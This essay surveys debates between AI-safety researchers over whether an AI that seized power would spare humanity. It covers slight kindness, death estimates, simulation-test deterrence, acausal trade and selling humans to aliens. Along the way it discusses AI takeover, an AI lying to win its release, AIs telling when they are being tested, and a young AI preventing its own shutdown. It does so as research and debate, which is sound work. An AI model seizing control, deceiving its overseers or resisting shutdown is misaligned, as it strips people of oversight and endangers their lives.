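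A gain of two days could still matter to AIs in a race. If their industries doubled every week, a two-day lead would keep one AI's industry about 22% larger than that of an otherwise equal rival. An AI might burn the forests for that advantage even if it would otherwise prefer to leave them standing.

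## Would slight kindness or caution be enough to save us?

An AI that gained almost nothing by killing humans would need only a slight reason to spare them. Some safety researchers who reject the other reassurances take this one seriously, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have argued about it at length. Christiano thinks an AI that seized power might well care about humans a tiny bit, which could be enough to keep them alive. Soares thinks that if it cared at all, it would almost certainly care in the wrong way.

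Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he thinks that allowing a takeover would probably be an irreversible mistake even if it didn't.

### How much is a trillionth?

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weaker creatures want, and he measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on them. He is interested in very small shares, enough for a trivial effort but not a big sacrifice. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans.

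A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on what weak creatures want. A millionth is about $100 million a year, and the RSPCA, a British animal charity, alone has a larger income than that. People do kill farm animals, but they get a lot of food from it, and Christiano doubts they would kill cows for an arbitrarily small benefit.

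Whether such shares would save us depends on how much an AI would have to give up to spare us. To let Earth keep its sunlight, it would give up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output if the gap in its Dyson swarm followed Earth, and about 40 parts in a million if the gap stayed open along Earth's whole orbit. The AI might also have to delay its expansion to avoid overheating Earth. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, each year of delay would put about one galaxy out of four billion beyond its reach.

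| Share the AI will spend | Sunlight, if the gap follows Earth | Sunlight, if the gap is a full ring | Delay it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth | Covers the cost 2,200 times over | 40 times too small | 4,000 years |
| A billionth | Covers the cost twice over | 40,000 times too small | 4 years |
| A trillionth | 450 times too small | 40 million times too small | A day and a half |

The sunlight columns apply to an AI that has only this solar system. If it expected to reach four billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a trillionth of its future resources would be 400 million stars, and it would need to leave us only one. Its main loss would then come from waiting. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources would accept that delay, but one willing to give up only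 a trillionth would accept just a twentieth of it.

### Where would the kindness come from?

Christiano understands Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth. He considers this confidence unfounded. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know, and their kindness is above a millionth, so it would take a strong argument to show that AIs will be a million times less kind. An AI's preferences will probably be messy, like ours, and the more things it cares about, the more likely it is that one of them is the welfare of weaker creatures.

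One possible objection is that we ask whether AIs will be kind because we happen to be kind, when kindness may be just a quirk of our species. Christiano replies that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, whatever the species itself was like. The objection would work against someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do.

Yudkowsky traces human kindness to about ten accidents of our history. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, and used empathy to predict what others would do. He expects an AI's history to lack these accidents. Christiano thinks the length of this list weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because kindness that can arise in many ways shouldn't be rare. Suppose each of ten causes has a 50% chance of being present in a given kind of mind. If any one is enough for slight kindness, 99.9% of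 minds will have it, but if all ten are necessary, fewer than one in a thousand will. Christiano thinks the causes on Yudkowsky's list add up, which is closer to the first case. But the 99.9% assumes that the causes are independent, and an AI might lack all ten because it didn't evolve.

AIs could become kind for different reasons than humans did. Developers train language models to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward the models for at least seeming kind. Yudkowsky expects this to produce a distorted substitute for kindness. Christiano finds it odd to be sure of this when weaker pressures made humans kind and humans stayed kind in modern conditions.

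Christiano takes one objection more seriously. Evolution shaped our kindness while our ancestors weren't clever enough to calculate exactly when kindness would benefit them, and it might have removed the kindness that didn't if it had kept working on us as we became more intelligent. Developers do keep training AIs as they become more intelligent, so training might remove an AI's kindness too. Christiano replies that this would happen only if kindness lowered the AI's reward, and he accepts that an AI would eventually lose its kindness after enough training on tasks where it was a serious handicap. Training agents to beat rivals in business or war might have this effect, though training a chatbot to comfort people shouldn't.

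Soares restated Christiano's argument in terms of probabilities. We have seen one kind of intelligent mind, and it cares about others, so we might start with a 50% chance that the next kind will too. The peculiarities of human history might bring this down to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%. This is a good argument against being nearly certain that AIs won't care, but it gives little reason to rely on their kindness, because a single example is weak evidence either way.

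### Pseudokindness

Soares admits that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing weak creatures what they want, in precisely the right way, people might well have enjoyable lives. He calls this "pseudokindness", because he thinks "kindness" makes us picture a kind human. But an AI could care about what people want in many ways, and he thinks few of them would give people lives they'd be glad to have.

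He and Yudkowsky list some of these ways in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. An AI might grant every wish that fits within a small budget of energy and matter, and humanity would die out the first time someone wished for it. It might count all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave the copies alone, and the first copy to master the system could rule the others until the stars died. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

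They also expect the AI's other preferences to distort its concern for us. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they might change it so that larvae no longer ate other animals alive, or at least so that the victims felt no pain. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to improve them. Suppose it gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each human it leaves unchanged and 1.01 from each human it edits. It will edit everyone, even though it values ordinary humans almost as much.

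Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound much harder than it is. If you try to help someone and they hate it, you try something else. He expects most people to treat a weaker species this way, though a few strict utilitarians might not. An AI wouldn't have to work out humanity's deepest wishes, because it could respect people's autonomy and avoid anything they considered as bad as death. He imagines creatures waiting for humans to arrive on their planet. One hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, while another predicts that human help will be as bad as murder, a prediction Christiano finds strange.

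His answer works well against the nematode paradise, since humans would object to it immediately, but less well against wishes. Soares is thinking of people who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen. Someone might ask the AI to make them less anxious, then less easily bored, then happy with whatever they have, until they want nothing and do nothing. Soares points out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. A cautious AI could avoid this by giving people no new powers, but then it would have to care about more than granting wishes.

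People who mean to help don't always stop when someone objects, either. From about 1910 to 1970, Australian authorities took between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from their families. Many officials believed they were helping, but they also wanted the children to live like white Australians, so they carried on despite the parents' protests. Soares fears this kind of distortion. However, most of the children survived, and later governments apologised. Even badly distorted concern can be much better than indifference, especially if the people it hurts can eventually change the minds of those in power, which humans under a superintelligence might not be able to do.

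Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view during their exchange. He said the discussion had made him think an AI was somewhat more likely to keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He still expected people to end up dead, but wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90%.

### A weak preference or a small share?

Even an AI that preferred us alive might kill us if sparing us meant giving up something it valued more. A reader of Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. It would lose as many points by killing eight billion people as by giving up eight million stars, so it wouldn't kill everyone to gain one solar system. But if each year of delay meant losing a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would wait only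 about 40 minutes to save everyone.

Christiano's argument therefore depends on the AI becoming more generous as it gets wealthier. Many people give more to charity when they earn more. But an AI that assigned a fixed value to each human life might be willing to give up millions of stars to save us and still let us die, because it could gain billions of stars by hurrying.

### Greenblatt's estimates

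Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that a slight motive could be enough, but still expects that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average. He puts the chance of extinction, given a takeover, at about 25%. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative question. His definition of death includes changing people without their consent in ways they would find as bad as death, so some of the outcomes Soares fears would count as deaths in these figures.

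| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance, including extinction, that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants to kill people or drastically change them | 4% | 8% chance, including extinction, of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry hasn't killed everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

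For the industry figure, Greenblatt starts from an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, which might come from its own preferences or from trade with others who care about us. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He then raises this estimate, partly because he gives a 30% chance that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on us.

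A slight motive to spare us might fail if the AI was very impatient, or if it was racing other AIs and couldn't agree with them to slow down. The AI might also never get round to acting on it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work. Humanity as a whole would surely have paid something to save the great auk, a large flightless seabird. But the people who would have paid weren't there in 1844, when a few men killed the last known breeding pair on an island off Iceland, reportedly because a merchant wanted specimens.

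Mild kindness is also a poor defence during a takeover. Suppose an AI would give up a millionth of its future resources to keep people alive, and killing most of them would raise its chance of success from 90% to 91%. That one percentage point is worth 10,000 times as much to the AI as what it would give up to keep people alive. It would spare them only if killing them raised its chances by less than one in a million. But killing people could instead lower its chances, since it would provoke resistance and lose the AI its human allies. Greenblatt thinks the number of deaths could be anything from almost nobody to a majority of people.

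Christiano expects conflict to be the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover, because AIs at war with one another might be unable to spare even a few days to protect us. This danger depends on the number of AIs and how evenly matched they are, so a balance of power among them could make their slight kindness less useful to us.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that an AI would kill around half of humanity. He compares superintelligence to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. He argues that people would fight an AI that was, for example, boiling the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to wipe them out. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive or only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people,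 and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

Levin's argument is strongest against slow, visible destruction, since people would have time to respond. But resistance might pose little threat to an AI that had already disarmed people. Levin's estimate differs a lot from Greenblatt's, but Greenblatt thinks differences of this size shouldn't usually change what anyone does about AI.

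### Is this a test?

An AI that doesn't care about humans at all might still spare us out of caution. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) speaks directly to AIs and gives them about 40 arguments for sparing us. Turchin expects AIs to read everything people have written about AI. He is writing mainly for a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. He estimates that our atoms would be worth less than one part in 100 billion to it. Even a small chance that killing us would be a mistake could outweigh the value of those atoms.

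One such mistake would be to kill us in a simulation, an artificial world that the AI couldn't tell from the real one. Turchin describes Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise that, if humans built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't one of the simulated ones, so it would have a reason to spare humanity.

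This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth having. Turchin answers two of the usual objections:

- An AI might ignore unlikely rewards on principle, so that nobody could manipulate it with them. Turchin replies that being in a simulation may not be unlikely, and suggests that the chance is probably above 50%.
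- For every imaginary being that rewards sparing humans, there could be another that rewards killing them. Turchin replies that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that spares people can still kill them later.

His second reply gives an AI a good reason to wait if it would lose little by waiting. But this would only delay the threat to people, and the AI would have less reason to keep waiting as it learned more about the world. Waiting could also be dangerous for a young AI, since people might shut it down or build a rival. Turchin argues that the AI could prevent this without killing them.

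### Ten planets for sparing one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes rewards instead. If our descendants control their AIs and settle much of the universe, they could simulate many societies about to build advanced AI and watch what each AI does after it takes over. To pass the test, an AI has to prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and alter its own mind so that it will never harm them. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, while one that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

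Let *q* be the chance that the AI is in such a test. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets if it is in the test, and gives up one planet, Earth, if it isn't. It should spare them if

*10q > 1 − q*

which is true whenever *q* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

The reward would have to be much larger if sparing us also delayed the AI. A month's delay could lose it a twelfth of a galaxy, or about eight billion stars. An AI that thought it had an even chance of being in a test would then want at least eight billion stars as its reward. Our descendants might still be able to give it that many, because that is only one in every 50 billion of the stars in four billion galaxies.

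Matolcsi would offer less for worse treatment. An AI would get two planets if it permanently left only some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran accurate, conscious copies of them. He would offer a different deal to an AI that cared only about its own survival. It would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, but would have a 50% chance of surviving if it merely left people alone and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily.

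Soares had already argued against several plans of this kind. He thinks an AI could tell when it had reached the real world, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could build. The AI could run an enormous calculation and check whether the answer was right. Matolcsi replies that our descendants could build far better simulations than we can. He also wants the AI to make its commitment before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation, and would fail any AI that put effort into checking first.

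So the plan depends on a period when an AI is powerful enough to take over but can't yet tell whether the world is real. Today's leading models can often tell when people are testing them, though these tests are much cruder than those Matolcsi has in mind. The AI would also have to make a promise that it couldn't break after becoming far more intelligent, and that its successors would keep. Human developers have much the same problem with AI, and the AI might not be able to solve it in time either.

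Soares also doubts that anyone running a simulation would reward kindness to humans in particular, rather than skill at pursuing a goal or, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi reasonably replies that the people with the best reason to simulate Earth just before superintelligence are probably those whose ancestors lived through it, and that some of them would want to save others from the same danger. He promises to pay for such simulations himself, hoping to give future AIs evidence that someone will.

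### Can the survivors afford it?

Matolcsi's plan is a form of acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. Humans who control their AI offer a reward for sparing humans who don't control theirs, perhaps in another version of history. An AI that spares people in the real world never receives the reward. It spares them because doing so has the better expected result before it knows which world it is in.

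Suppose humans have a chance *p* of controlling their AI, and sparing humans costs an escaped AI an amount *C*. For an AI that always wants more resources, the survivors have to pay a total of more than

*C × (1 − p) ÷ p*

If *p* is 20%, they have to give more than four times what the AI gives up, and if it is 1%, more than 99 times. Running more simulations doesn't reduce the total, because it makes the AI more confident that it is in a test but also means that more AIs have to be rewarded.

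Soares thinks *p* could be far smaller than our own uncertainty suggests. We might give success a 20% chance because we don't know what will happen, even if almost every version of history that starts from here ends the same way. In his example, humans succeed only if 75 coin tosses all come up heads, which has a chance of about one in 4 × 10²². Four billion galaxies hold only about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so the survivors couldn't get the losers a single star even by trading away everything they had.

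Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that. He also sees no reason to count only the versions of history that branch off from today. Versions that split from ours 200 years ago would differ much more, and people might have controlled AI in more of them. Nobody can measure the odds for either group.

The survivors might also prefer to use their resources for themselves. Soares suspects that one large flourishing civilisation is worth more than two small ones, and that buying planets for others would therefore be a bad trade. Matolcsi replies that many people would gladly give up a few planets to stop everyone on another Earth from dying, and that only some of them need to contribute. He thinks it would be misleading to warn parents that AI will kill their children while refusing to give up a few planets to reduce the danger, because those planets might be more fun to use for something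 else.

### Why we can't make the deal ourselves

Some people hope that, even without any simulations, a sufficiently rational AI would reward humanity for creating it. Soares replies that even a perfectly rational AI cooperates only if doing so gets it more of what it wants. If people will release it no matter what it plans to do, it has no reason to reward them. He compares playing against such people to playing against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

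Suppose people have locked up an AI and offer to release it if it promises to give them half the universe later. They study it, decide there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise, and let it out because a quarter of the universe on average seems better than nothing. But they would also have released a lying AI that looked the same, and it would keep the whole universe. To make the promise worth keeping, people would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it was honest. Soares thinks anyone who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

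Our descendants wouldn't have this problem in Matolcsi's tests, because they could watch what an AI did before they paid it.

### Would aliens pay for us?

An AI might also keep humans because it could one day sell them. If it expanded through space for long enough, it might meet aliens who felt sorry for us and had something it wanted. Suppose saving us takes a billionth of its resources, and it sees a 1% chance of meeting aliens who would trade the equivalent of a millionth of its resources for us. Its expected return is then ten times what it used to save us.

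This bargain, unlike most of those with distant civilisations, is an ordinary sale, and Soares considers it plausible. But the AI could use fewer resources by scanning our brains, killing us and storing the scans. Greenblatt guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth. The AI would keep people alive if it expected buyers to pay enough extra for them. Otherwise, everyone now alive might die and copies of them might wake up millions of years later in an alien zoo, which Soares thinks most people would call death.

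The aliens would also have to care about us in particular. The reader who imagined the AI with points put the chance that trade with aliens would save us at only 5–10%, because kind aliens might be just as happy to create a trillion cheerful beings of their own. Greenblatt is more hopeful, since even a tiny fraction of aliens might be enough if they spent a reasonable share of their resources on saving us. But a kind buyer might have to outbid a cruel one, because an AI that didn't care about us would sell to whoever paid more.
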